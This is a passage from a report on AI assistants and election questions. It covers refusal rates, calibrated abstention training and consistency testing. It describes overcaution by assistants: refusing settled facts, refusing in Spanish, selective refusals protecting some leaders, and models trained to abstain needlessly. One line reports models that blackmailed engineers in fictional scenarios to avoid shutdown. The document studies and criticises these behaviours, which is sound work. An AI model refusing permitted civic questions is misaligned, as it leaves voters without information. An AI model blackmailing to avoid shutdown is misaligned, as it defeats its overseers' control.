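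A link beside the answer should work better than both, but only if people use it. In a Pew study of Americans' browsing in March 2025, people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked a link in it on about 1% of visits. At that rate, adding a link raises the average value of the deadline answer from 5 to 5.05, while making the answer right 99% of the time raises it to 9.6. Someone about to vote may be more likely to click than someone looking up a recipe, and a banner is more noticeable than a small link. Even so, putting official data into the answer, as OpenAI does, probably helps more voters than putting a link next to an answer the assistant found itself.

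Questions about political issues are different because they have no single official source. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied them in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*. It first surveyed 2,499 adults around the time of the 2024 general election. Among people who used chatbots, 32% had asked one for information relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.

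AISI then recruited 2,858 people for a series of randomised trials. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. Each participant researched two of the four issues, chosen at random, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount whether people had used a chatbot or a search engine. This held for all four issues, and even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive.

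The result weakens the case for blocking political questions on the grounds that chatbots misinform people. But it also suggests that a block may do little harm to someone who goes straight to a search engine, because that person will learn about as much there. Someone who gives up after a refusal will miss most of the benefit, because participants' beliefs improved most on the issues they had researched.

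The trials involved short sessions with a handful of models in one country, and covered issues that journalists and scientists have written about for years. They are much weaker evidence for questions about a county's registration deadline or a little-known school board candidate, where a search may turn up one outdated page.

### Who gets no answer

AI assistants are much more likely to leave questions unanswered in Spanish than in English. Before the midterms, Gardner's group put Spanish versions of four questions to seven AI platforms in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. On voting questions, 32% of the Spanish replies were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

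The figure combines deliberate refusals with technical failures, so it doesn't show that the assistants were being careful. Leaving more questions unanswered in Spanish could be sensible if an assistant detected that its Spanish answers were less reliable. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found worse answers in Spanish, and one of its researchers suggested that a shortage of Spanish sources may be part of the reason (ISD). But Arizona's registration deadline is the same whatever language a voter speaks, so an assistant that can read the date on an English page can state it in Spanish. Redirecting a Spanish-speaking voter to that English page could leave them no better off, and most of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were not in Spanish.

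Spotlight PA, an independent news organisation in Pennsylvania, built an Election Assistant for the 2024 election around prewritten question-and-answer pairs. A University of Pittsburgh team tried to make it misbehave before the launch and then analysed more than 3,000 queries and replies. Silva, Franz and Kroehler (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming a Newsbot*, report that the assistant was relatively safe, but that its restrictions limited the range of questions it could answer.

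The team had expected false or biased answers to be the main dangers, but they also came to worry about non-answers, because readers can take a vague refusal as a sign of editorial bias or an attempt to hide something. They advise explaining what the tool covers and how to rephrase the question. Instead of "I can't answer that", an election assistant might reply, "I only have information on how to vote in Pennsylvania. For candidates' positions, try our voter guide." The team also found that checking translations took people a lot of time, which may help explain why companies that prepare careful answers in English do not always do the same in Spanish.

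### What happened when chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. In August 2024, the chatbots gave no answer to 31% of its prompts, but a year later they answered all of them. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) notes that the share of replies repeating a false claim nearly doubled over the same period.

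| Reply to a prompt about a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |

For every 100 prompts, there were 31 fewer silences, 14 more corrections and 17 more falsehoods. If silence does no harm, that is an improvement only when a falsehood does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a correction does good. Few people would accept that ratio for a false report that prosecutors have charged someone.

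In 2024, the chatbots may have declined the prompts they were most likely to get wrong. If they handled the other prompts the same way a year later, they repeated the falsehood on 55% of the prompts they would previously have declined, compared with 26% of the rest. But NewsGuard used different false claims each year, and by 2025 more chatbots were searching the web, where they could pick up falsehoods from unreliable sites. Declining fewer prompts may therefore explain only part of the increase in repeated falsehoods. NewsGuard also writes some prompts to imitate people trying to spread misinformation, which makes its test harder than ordinary use.

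These figures support abstention more than refusal. A chatbot that declined to answer only the prompts it was likely to get wrong would have avoided many of the 17 falsehoods and kept many of the 14 corrections, while a block on news would have lost all 65.

### Whether refusing takes a side

In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives a political reason for answering. Under the heading "No topic is off limits", it says that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is "itself a form of agenda" that "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". OpenAI is making claims about both the purpose of a refusal and its effect.

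The best evidence for the claim about effects comes from refusals to criticise people in power. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, tested how AI models handle political criticism. PBS News' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles, but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Claude evidently had no general rule against political pamphlets. Its refusals protected the leaders who already restrict criticism the most, which fits OpenAI's claim about the status quo.

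These refusals don't show that anyone had an agenda. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* suggests that AI products could be spreading governments' restrictions "inadvertently". A model might learn from its training text that criticism of a king is dangerous in one country and routine in another, even if no developer wanted to protect the king.

Refusing to answer can also work against the status quo. In June 2024, Wired reported that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot would not say who had won the 2020 presidential election. Courts and state officials had confirmed the accepted account, that Joe Biden won. The refusals treated a settled result as an open question, which gave a little help to the people disputing it.

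OpenAI's claim is harder to defend when an assistant blocks questions about all sides equally. Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals against a model when they measure political bias, and doubts that declining to discuss a topic is obviously biased. An assistant that refuses every question about every candidate treats them all the same. It may still favour the better-known ones, because voters who have never heard of a challenger lose more from the refusals than voters who already know the incumbent. But those voters could learn about the challenger elsewhere, and a company that blocks election questions because its model gets them wrong has a non-political reason for doing so.

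OpenAI's claim is therefore too broad, though its warning is useful. An assistant takes a side when its refusals protect some people and not others, or when they withhold a fact that one side denies. Swapping the names in a request can reveal unequal protection. Withheld facts are harder to detect because the assistant might refuse both sides equally often, so someone would have to check whether the refused question had a well-established answer.

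### Whether to recommend a candidate

OpenAI's rule against avoiding topics does not require ChatGPT to choose between politicians. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks ChatGPT which of two presidents it prefers. In the approved reply, ChatGPT declines to pick a side and offers to discuss both presidents' policies.

Other companies' assistants usually do much the same. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports that none of six AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, would name a candidate when asked "who should I vote for". Evertune, a marketing company that tracks how AI products answer questions, tested only direct requests, and less direct ones may get a different result. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes how Mia Taylor, faced with dozens of local contests on a Los Angeles County ballot, photographed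 it and asked Claude for help. Claude named a candidate when asked a sharper question.

One reason to decline is that chatbots can be bad at giving voting advice. The Dutch data protection authority tested four of them before the 2025 general election by giving them the views of imaginary voters. They put one of the same two parties first in 56% of cases and almost never chose some others, even for voters whose views exactly matched one of those others. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* likewise describes ChatGPT and Gemini as tending to favour certain parties when asked for advice.

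The advice may also be unstable. MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen leading models almost daily during the 2024 campaign. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the models were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits they associated with each candidate shifted over time. Two voters with the same priorities could therefore get different recommendations if they worded the question differently or asked in different weeks.

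Chatbots can also change people's minds, which makes bad advice more serious. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation with a model told to persuade them. The conversation was more persuasive than a written message from the same model, by 41% (2.94 percentage points) for GPT-4o and 52% (3.60 points) for GPT-4.5. The participants had not asked for advice, so these figures don't measure how much a requested recommendation would sway a voter.

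An assistant that declines to name a candidate could still sway a voter with a one-sided list of facts. The Spokesman-Review reports that researchers in a related set of experiments thought chatbots persuaded people mainly by citing a lot of evidence, some of it inaccurate. In one trial, the chatbots became about half as persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts.

The case for giving more help is that many voters will otherwise guess, copy a party's list or leave part of the ballot blank. Voting advice applications already give limited help by asking for a voter's views on policies and showing which parties or candidates come closest. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which the political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who did not identify with a party to use a chatbot of this kind. The chatbot built the conversation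 around each person's priorities, and the researchers found large gains in knowledge.

Users of another prototype, described in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), also tended to agree that they understood the political landscape better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. These ratings were self-reported, though, and people who already liked AI reported larger gains.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating requests for voting advice and requests for information about candidates as the same thing. An assistant can't be 90% sure of the right answer to "Who should I vote for?" because it depends on what the voter values. But "Which of these candidates wants to build more housing and run more buses?" is largely a factual question, and an assistant that refuses to answer it withholds information voters need to make up their own minds.

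Voters who list their priorities and ask for the closest match fall in between. Refusing them on principle is hard to justify, since established voting guides have offered such matches for decades. The Dutch results are a better reason for caution, because those chatbots often failed at this kind of matching. Until an assistant passes a similar test, it would do better to show each candidate's position on each priority, with a source, and let the voter judge which candidate is closest.

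## Training an assistant to match its caution to the stakes

Blocks, banners and links work only for topics that a company thought of in advance. An assistant can be careful about an accusation that no rule covers only if it has learned when an answer is worth the risk. The usual way of training models on factual questions teaches them to guess instead.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess

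In reinforcement learning, a model generates several responses to a question, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring ones. If the question has a known answer, the usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores lower than declining to answer.

This scoring also gives a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded answer, so it doesn't reward the model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a model this way on questions about short passages. It got much better at those questions, but on six other question sets the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy widened from 40 to 46 percentage points.

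### Penalising errors during training

Mohamadi and colleagues propose a small change that they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer now loses λ points. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of questions with known answers, and add an instruction that permits "I don't know".
2. Have the model write eight responses to each question.
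3. Score each response +1, 0 or −λ, and take off λ/2 if the program can't read it.
4. Adjust the model towards the responses that beat the average for their question.

The best policy under these scores is to answer when confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the threshold derived earlier. But the model can learn this only if its eight responses include both answers and abstentions. Terven and colleagues point out that, in their version of the method, comparing eight answers with each other gives the model no information about whether to answer at all.

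The first tests used logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. A small model trained without a penalty answered nearly all of them and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. These models declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles but 60–95% of the hard ones.

Larger penalties were more likely to make the model decline even easy puzzles. With λ at 10, it was declining 97% of them by step 80 of training, but 10% by step 300. With λ at 20, it ended up declining everything.

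The researchers also trained a somewhat larger model on difficult competition problems from a set called MATH, using a separate copy for each penalty.

| Penalty in training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 is worthwhile because it avoids about five errors per 100 questions and loses only about one right answer. Raising it from 5 to 10 avoids 2.5 errors and loses 19 right answers, or nearly eight for each error avoided. The second increase would be worthwhile for the criminal charge, where the illustrative penalty is 9, but not for the registration deadline, where it is 3.

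Civic questions depend more on knowing facts than on solving puzzles, so a third test, on medical exam questions, is a closer comparison. With λ at 5, a small model answered only 7% of the questions but got 87% of those right. It was similarly selective on a second medical exam with a different style of question, answering 6% and getting 86% of those right. With λ at 10 it answered almost nothing, which was reasonable because the threshold was 91% and no version of the model had been that accurate.

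An assistant that answers questions about both films and criminal charges needs to vary its caution from one question to the next. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained a single model on MATH with a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, chosen at random and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separately trained copies. A model trained on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. The researchers suggest that the model partly treated the changing penalties as noise and learned one level of caution.

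### How penalties can teach silence

Another paper, *KARL* (2026), also reports that rewards of +1, 0 and −1 often lead a model to abstain on every question. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions earn the highest reward in those groups, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to find right answers.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the model may then stay silent. Suppose it answers with probability π. The push that training gives this probability is proportional to

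π × (1 − π)

When π is 50%, this equals 0.25. When π is 0.1%, it is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller. If a model almost never answers, training has almost no chance to reward the answers it would get right. Developers often add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the usual version of this term shrinks by the same factor, so it can't fix the problem.

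The researchers tested this by mixing questions a model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's typical chance of answering an easier question fell from 100% to below 1%, though it still got 94–97% of those questions right when forced to answer. It kept answering them if the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so the hard questions had caused it to stop. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps and in a single run.

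A developer could easily miss this. The average score rises towards zero as the model falls silent, which looks like progress.

One common training algorithm can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty, because it divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and the other is wrong. The wrong answer's adjusted score is −2.65 whether the penalty is 9 or 1, because a smaller penalty also shrinks the spread. So once answers are rare, a developer who sets the penalty for a 90% threshold is in effect training for a 50% threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of the algorithm without this division.

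*TIAR* (2026) proposes scoring abstention according to how often the model gets the question right in training. Abstaining earns 1 point if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed, so the model is penalized for declining questions it can usually answer. But if right and wrong answers still score +1 and −1, the model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The scores would have to change to make it require more confidence before answering a question about a criminal charge.

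### Training confidence and setting the threshold later

Damani and colleagues avoid the problem by making the model answer every question and state its confidence, q. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses this score:

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

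2pq − q²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the answer's chance of being right, p. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the model receives an average reward of 0.64 for stating 80%, 0.60 for stating 100% and 0.55 for stating 50%. The highest average reward for an answer is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

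Both parts of the formula are necessary. Without the first y, a model could get a perfect score by giving a nonsensical answer with 0% confidence. Something similar may have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where a small model abstained on 3.1% of questions before it was trained on mathematics with a reward labelled "Brier Score", and on 98.8% afterwards.

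On the passage questions, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer them, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with RLCR and 37 with ordinary training. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62% and 63% respectively. On the six other question sets, the gap was 21 points with RLCR and 46 with ordinary training, so RLCR's confidence was still too inaccurate for a 90% threshold to be reliable.

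RLCR's formula contains no λ, so the developer can choose the threshold after training and set a higher one for a criminal charge than for a film's release year. If people later decided that false accusations deserved a higher penalty, the developer could raise the threshold for criminal charges without retraining the model.

This flexibility can mean fewer correct answers. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared an RLCR model, with the threshold applied afterwards, to their specialised copies. With the penalty at 10, both got under 3% of the questions wrong, but the RLCR model got 43% right and the specialised copy got 63%. At a penalty of 1, the two performed similarly. Separate copies may therefore be worth the trouble for a few very serious kinds of claim, provided training doesn't make them stop answering.

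### Thresholds inside and outside the model

Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to answer only if its probability of being correct exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt, either 50% or 90%. The model first judged whether its own answers to trivia questions were correct, and Moon turned these judgements into probabilities using questions with known answers. Moon then trained the model on examples that applied the threshold to these probabilities.

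Afterwards, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. At the 75% threshold, it answered 1%. Its caution also depended heavily on wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 90%.

Training on four thresholds helped. The new version answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But at thresholds it had not trained on, its choices never matched the rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring one, so it failed the test Moon had set in advance. The line about short replies still removed its caution. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better in its only run, so the failure may not be general.

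The alternative is to have ordinary software apply the threshold. The model writes an answer and judges it, and the software shows the answer only if the adjusted probability is high enough. With OLMo 3, this method scored better than never answering at thresholds from 30% to 75%, but slightly worse at 90%, the level needed for the criminal charge. Adjusting the probabilities also required enough questions with known answers. At 75%, the method did worse than never answering when Moon used 100 such questions, but better with 200.

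Terven and colleagues trained a second model to judge answers, using 8,000 that a program had marked right or wrong. On average across thresholds of 65% and 85%, it raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. Their attempts to train the answering model itself were inconclusive.

A developer may want a guaranteed limit on errors as well as a good average. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, used 200 questions with known answers to look for thresholds that would keep the error rate among a model's answers below a chosen limit with 95% confidence. Of the 22 combinations of eleven small models and two tasks, only three met a 20% limit and none met a 10% limit.

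The guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the 200 test questions. There are at most 150 current registration deadlines, one for each of three ways to register in fifty states, so to reach 200 a developer would probably have to add questions about past elections, when some of the rules were different.

### Training from written principles

All these methods need a program that can mark answers right or wrong. Written principles can also cover questions without an answer key, such as whether a careful report of an arrest is fair to the person arrested.

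In the podcast interview *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses Claude's constitution in both supervised learning, where a model imitates example responses, and reinforcement learning. Anthropic described a related method, character training, in 2024. Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait such as honesty, produced several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic then used the rankings for further training.

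Under its constitution, Claude should weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is and how many people it would affect. The constitution also describes the risk of being "too unhelpful or overly cautious" as just as real as the risk of being harmful or dishonest. This supports counting what people lose when Claude stays silent, but Claude has to judge how large that loss is.

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target for training and testing models. The Spec is more direct about stakes, since it asks models to express uncertainty more explicitly when a mistake would be worse for the user. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which teaches models the text of OpenAI's policies and trains them to reason about those policies before answering. Neither document gives numbers for b and c, so a model trained on them might learn that a false accusation is serious but not whether to require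 80% or 95% confidence.

There is some evidence that this kind of training works broadly. OpenAI tests its models on scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible, and reports that newer models comply better across its sections, although a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer policies. But OpenAI warns that a model can give the right responses in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. A model might learn from medical examples to hedge whenever a drug is named, and still treat an accusation of fraud casually. OpenAI says that training a model to express calibrated uncertainty, like training several other behaviours, often requires its own technique.

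The Decoder reports that Anthropic makes a similar point about narrow rules, giving "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of one that can backfire. A rule to send every election question to an official site could backfire in the same way if it taught a model that redirecting people matters more than helping them.

Anthropic has also studied whether explaining its reasons changes how Claude behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with models that had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Success on that problem would be encouraging, but blackmail is wrong however confident the model is. Whether to report a criminal charge depends on the model's confidence, so it has to learn that 99% is enough and 60% is not.

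### Putting the pieces together

The most promising design for civic questions combines these methods. Written principles would help the model estimate the possible effects of a wrong answer, confidence training would help it estimate how likely it is to be right, and software outside the model would compare the options.

Suppose a voter asks, "Can I still register?" The assistant first considers the worst plausible mistake, giving a date that is too late. With the earlier values of 10 for a right date and −30 for a wrong one, the confidence threshold for giving a date is 75%. The deadline depends on the state, so the assistant asks which state the voter lives in. The voter answers, and the assistant remembers a deadline of October 5 with 70% confidence.

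Answering now would be worth −2 on average. Searching first, if it raised confidence to 95%, would be worth 7 after subtracting 1 for the search, so the assistant searches. If it finds the state's page for this election, its confidence might reach 97%. It then gives the date plainly, names the election office as the source, and mentions any later chance to register in person.

The search might instead find only an article about the previous election, leaving the assistant 65% sure. A plain answer would then be worth −4 and a hedged one 4.1, using the earlier values for hedging. A link to the election office is worth 5, so the assistant provides the link and says that it couldn't confirm the date. It could add what the article reported, as long as it says that the deadline might have changed since then.

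| Part of the design | What researchers have shown | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the stakes | Models can learn from a penalty that someone supplies | A model that sets a suitable penalty for a civic claim |
| Estimating confidence | RLCR came within 3 points of accuracy on familiar questions | Similar results on new subjects, including civic ones |
| Applying the threshold | Software can do this exactly | Probabilities sound enough for a 90% threshold |
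| Deciding whether to search | Dong and colleagues' method did well in guessing games | Tests with real searches and civic stakes |
| Choosing attribution | OpenAI's Spec gives examples of good attributed answers | A reliable way to reward them in training |

The design also needs a sensible next step for when a model declines to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues tried passing each MATH problem their most cautious model declined to progressively less cautious ones. This got 90% of the problems right with an average of 1.6 attempts, but the error rate rose to 10%, nearly as high as that of the model trained without a penalty. When a claim could hurt someone, an assistant should pass it to a search tool instead of a less cautious model.

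### Ways the training could go wrong

A model might learn to be cautious about political words instead of serious claims. Suppose half the civic training questions concern recent arrests, which the model can't know about from memory, and half concern settled facts, such as who won an election. Che and colleagues' results suggest that training on the arrest questions could teach the model to stop answering the questions about settled facts. Moon's results show that an unrelated phrase can easily control whether a model abstains, and a word like "senator" might do the same. Developers could reduce this risk by including many harmless questions about politics and some serious ones about entertainment, so that the topic doesn't predict the right response.

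Another danger is that the model abstains on questions it would answer correctly, because abstaining avoids the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi and colleagues list puzzles that their unpenalised model solved every time but that the model trained with λ at 10 needlessly declined about 70% of the time. The same model always declined two other puzzles that the unpenalised one solved 86–88% of the time, which is defensible when the threshold for answering is 91%. A developer can tell these cases apart by making a model answer the questions it declined and checking how often it is right.

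The reasons a model gives for abstaining may not show whether abstaining avoided an error. In 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers examined, the model cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". They found similar explanations whether or not abstaining had avoided an error. An assistant that tells a voter "I couldn't confirm the date" should have tried to confirm it, and its developer can check the record of its searches to see whether it did.

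Labels for stakes could bring the raters' politics into the model. Suppose raters treat a false accusation against their own party's politicians as 19 times as harmful as a true one is useful, but use a ratio of only 4 for the other party. The assistant would then need 95% confidence to report an accusation against the raters' party, but only 80% for the other party. At 90% confidence, it would report an accusation against the other party and withhold an equally well-supported one against the raters' own. Developers could hide names and parties from the raters, recruit raters with different political views, and ask them about specific features, such as whether the harm is reversible, instead of how serious the accusation feels.

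Finally, many civic answers are hard to grade. Even short factual answers are sometimes graded wrongly. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that their program had marked wrong, mostly because it required an exact match with a listed answer. They had not chosen the responses to be typical, so 40 in 150 isn't the program's error rate. But under a penalty of 9, a model would lose 9 points each time a correct answer was marked wrong, which would train it not to answer.

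Longer answers add a grading problem. Che and colleagues warn that a grader that gives credit for hedged text weakens a model's incentive to report its confidence accurately. A developer could split an answer into separate claims and grade each one. This would work for "The *Herald* reported on Tuesday that prosecutors had charged him", but it is much harder to grade whether a neighbour who reads that sentence will conclude that the accused man is guilty.

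## Testing whether an assistant's caution is consistent

A developer who trains an assistant to take more care over serious claims may still not know whether the training worked. A useful test has to change one thing at a time and record which answers were right. Counting hedges or refusals is not enough, because an assistant can hedge more about politics without getting better at spotting its own mistakes.

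### What should change and what should stay the same

When a claim could do more harm, the assistant should check it more thoroughly. If the harm from an error grows faster than the benefit of a right answer, the assistant should also be more confident before stating the claim. Its caution should not depend on a politician's party, the user's language, the wording of the question or who is asking.

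| What the tester changes | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| A film festival's entry deadline becomes a voter registration deadline | Search more readily and prefer the official source |
| A report that a man won a local award becomes a report that he faces a fraud charge | Search more readily and need more confidence to repeat it |
| The accused politician's party | Behave the same |
| English becomes Spanish | Behave the same if the evidence is equally good |
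| "When does registration close?" becomes "How long have I got to register?" | Behave the same |
| The user's past chats suggest support for one party | Behave the same |

Details about the user should matter only if they change the right answer, as a voter's state does.

The assistant's stated confidence should also be calibrated on each subject separately, because pooling subjects can hide opposite errors.

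Finally, the assistant should hedge a much larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Most hedged answers may still be right. If "I think" signals 70% confidence, about 70% of the answers hedged that way should be right.

Consistency alone is a low standard, because an assistant that refuses every question treats all parties, languages and users alike and would pass the monotonicity check described earlier.

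### Building the test

Test questions should resemble the ones people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and only 0.01% included a question about whom or what to vote for. By Election Day, the share about elections or voting had risen above 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. A test limited to Senate races would miss the contests where voters rely on Claude most.

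Next, the tester has to match the questions for difficulty. One way is to tell several assistants to answer every question, record how often they get each one right, and pick equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions from each of entertainment, crime and elections. The facts should also be equally recent across topics. Otherwise, an assistant might search because a fact is new, and the tester might mistake that for caution about an important topic.

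Even well-matched questions differ in many ways, so the test also needs pairs that change only the stakes. The tester could write two versions of a short article from an invented local newspaper, one saying that a man has won a volunteering award and the other that prosecutors have charged him with fraud. Each claim rests on a single unconfirmed report, so if the assistant looks for a second source only for the fraud charge, it is responding to the stakes. Other pairs should compare a harmless political claim, such as a party's founding year, with a serious claim about entertainment, such as an actor's death. These would show whether the assistant is cautious only because a claim uses political words.

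Each kind of caution needs its own score.

| Score | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether each factual claim matches the answer key |
| Hedging | Whether the wording signals doubt about the claim |
| Searching | Whether the assistant searched, and how many pages it opened |
| Source quality | Whether it used the best available source, and whether the page supports the claim |
| Abstention | Whether it withheld an answer, and whether that answer would have been right |

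A single total would hide the differences between the things it combines. For example, Forum AI's 90% failure rate for election answers combined factual errors with bias and poor choices of source. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares how a model treats matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and scores the tone of the replies separately from how much they help. A model could help equally with both subjects and still describe one more warmly.

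Automated graders make a large test practical, but people need to check them. Moon had 300 replies labelled without showing the labellers which model wrote each reply or how the automated grader had marked it. On the 240 replies chosen at random, the main grader, a language model, matched the final labels 97.1% of the time, while a simpler program that looked for matching text did so 83.8% of the time. The choice of grader changed the verdict on two of the hypotheses Moon had fixed in advance.

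De la Fuente and colleagues also checked their coding when they compared languages. Seven analysts coded the answers to ordinary voter questions by hand, then reviewed 300 answers side by side from the cases where the English and Spanish codes differed most. Other testers should do the same, because inconsistent coding can be mistaken for a real difference between languages.

A fair test of abstention compares equal numbers of abstentions. If an assistant declines 100 questions, they should be the 100 it is most likely to get wrong. Moon compared the questions that models declined with an equal number for which the models had rated their own answers least likely to be correct. For every 100 abstentions, the models gave up about seven more correct answers than they would have by declining those lowest-rated questions instead. Moon warns that such comparisons are fragile, partly because a model's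 answer can change when the prompt does.

The tester should also report the error rate among the answers the assistant chose to give. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can rank its answers well by certainty and still make too many errors among those it gives. They also prove that a threshold for answering can meet an error limit on a sample of questions and exceed it on new ones. So a developer who picks a threshold with one set of questions should test it on another.

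### An example in which more hedging says less

In this invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions about films and 100 about elections, and gets 80 right in each group.

| | Films | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that it hedges | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Wrong answers that it hedges | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All answers that it hedges | 18 of 100 (18%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
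| Hedged answers that are wrong | 10 of 18 (56%) | 10 of 42 (24%) |
| Plain answers that are wrong | 10 of 82 (12%) | 10 of 58 (17%) |

The assistant hedged the same number of wrong answers on both subjects, and its 24 extra hedges on elections were all on right answers. A tester who only counted hedges would miss this and conclude that the assistant was more than twice as careful about elections.

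The extra hedging about elections made the assistant's hedges less informative. A reader who knows that the assistant is wrong 20% of the time should raise that estimate to 56% after seeing a hedged answer about a film, but only to 24% after seeing one about an election. The unhedged answers about elections are also less reliable, because the assistant hedged more of its correct answers, which left a higher share of wrong ones among the rest.

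The two subjects are easy to compare because the assistant is equally accurate on both. In general, if a is its accuracy, r the share of right answers it hedges and w the share of wrong answers it hedges, then

chance that a hedged answer is wrong = (1 − a)w / ((1 − a)w + ar)

If the assistant hedges right and wrong answers about sport at the same rates as those about films, but gets 95% of its sport answers right, only 21% of its hedged sport answers are wrong. That looks even worse than the figure for elections, although the assistant tells its right answers from its wrong ones as well as it does on films. When accuracy differs between subjects, a tester should therefore compare the hedging rates r and w directly.

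A test also needs enough wrong answers. With only 20, the 50% figure has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Cutting that to 10 points takes about 100 wrong answers, or about 500 questions per subject if the assistant is right 80% of the time.

### Anthropic's paired political prompts

The best-known test of political consistency comes from Anthropic. According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, it contains 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and ranges from formal essays to humour. The prompts in each pair ask about the same topic from opposite political perspectives. An AI grader then judges whether the replies are equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused.

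In November 2025, Fortune reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. By April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October it reported 99% for its three 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on The Stochastic Parrot, a site that AI systems run. The site found no published number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error for the October result.

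Its own test of 36 pairs shows why repeat runs matter. GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version of one email request in 7 of 10 runs and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. A tester who ran each version once could easily have seen no difference.

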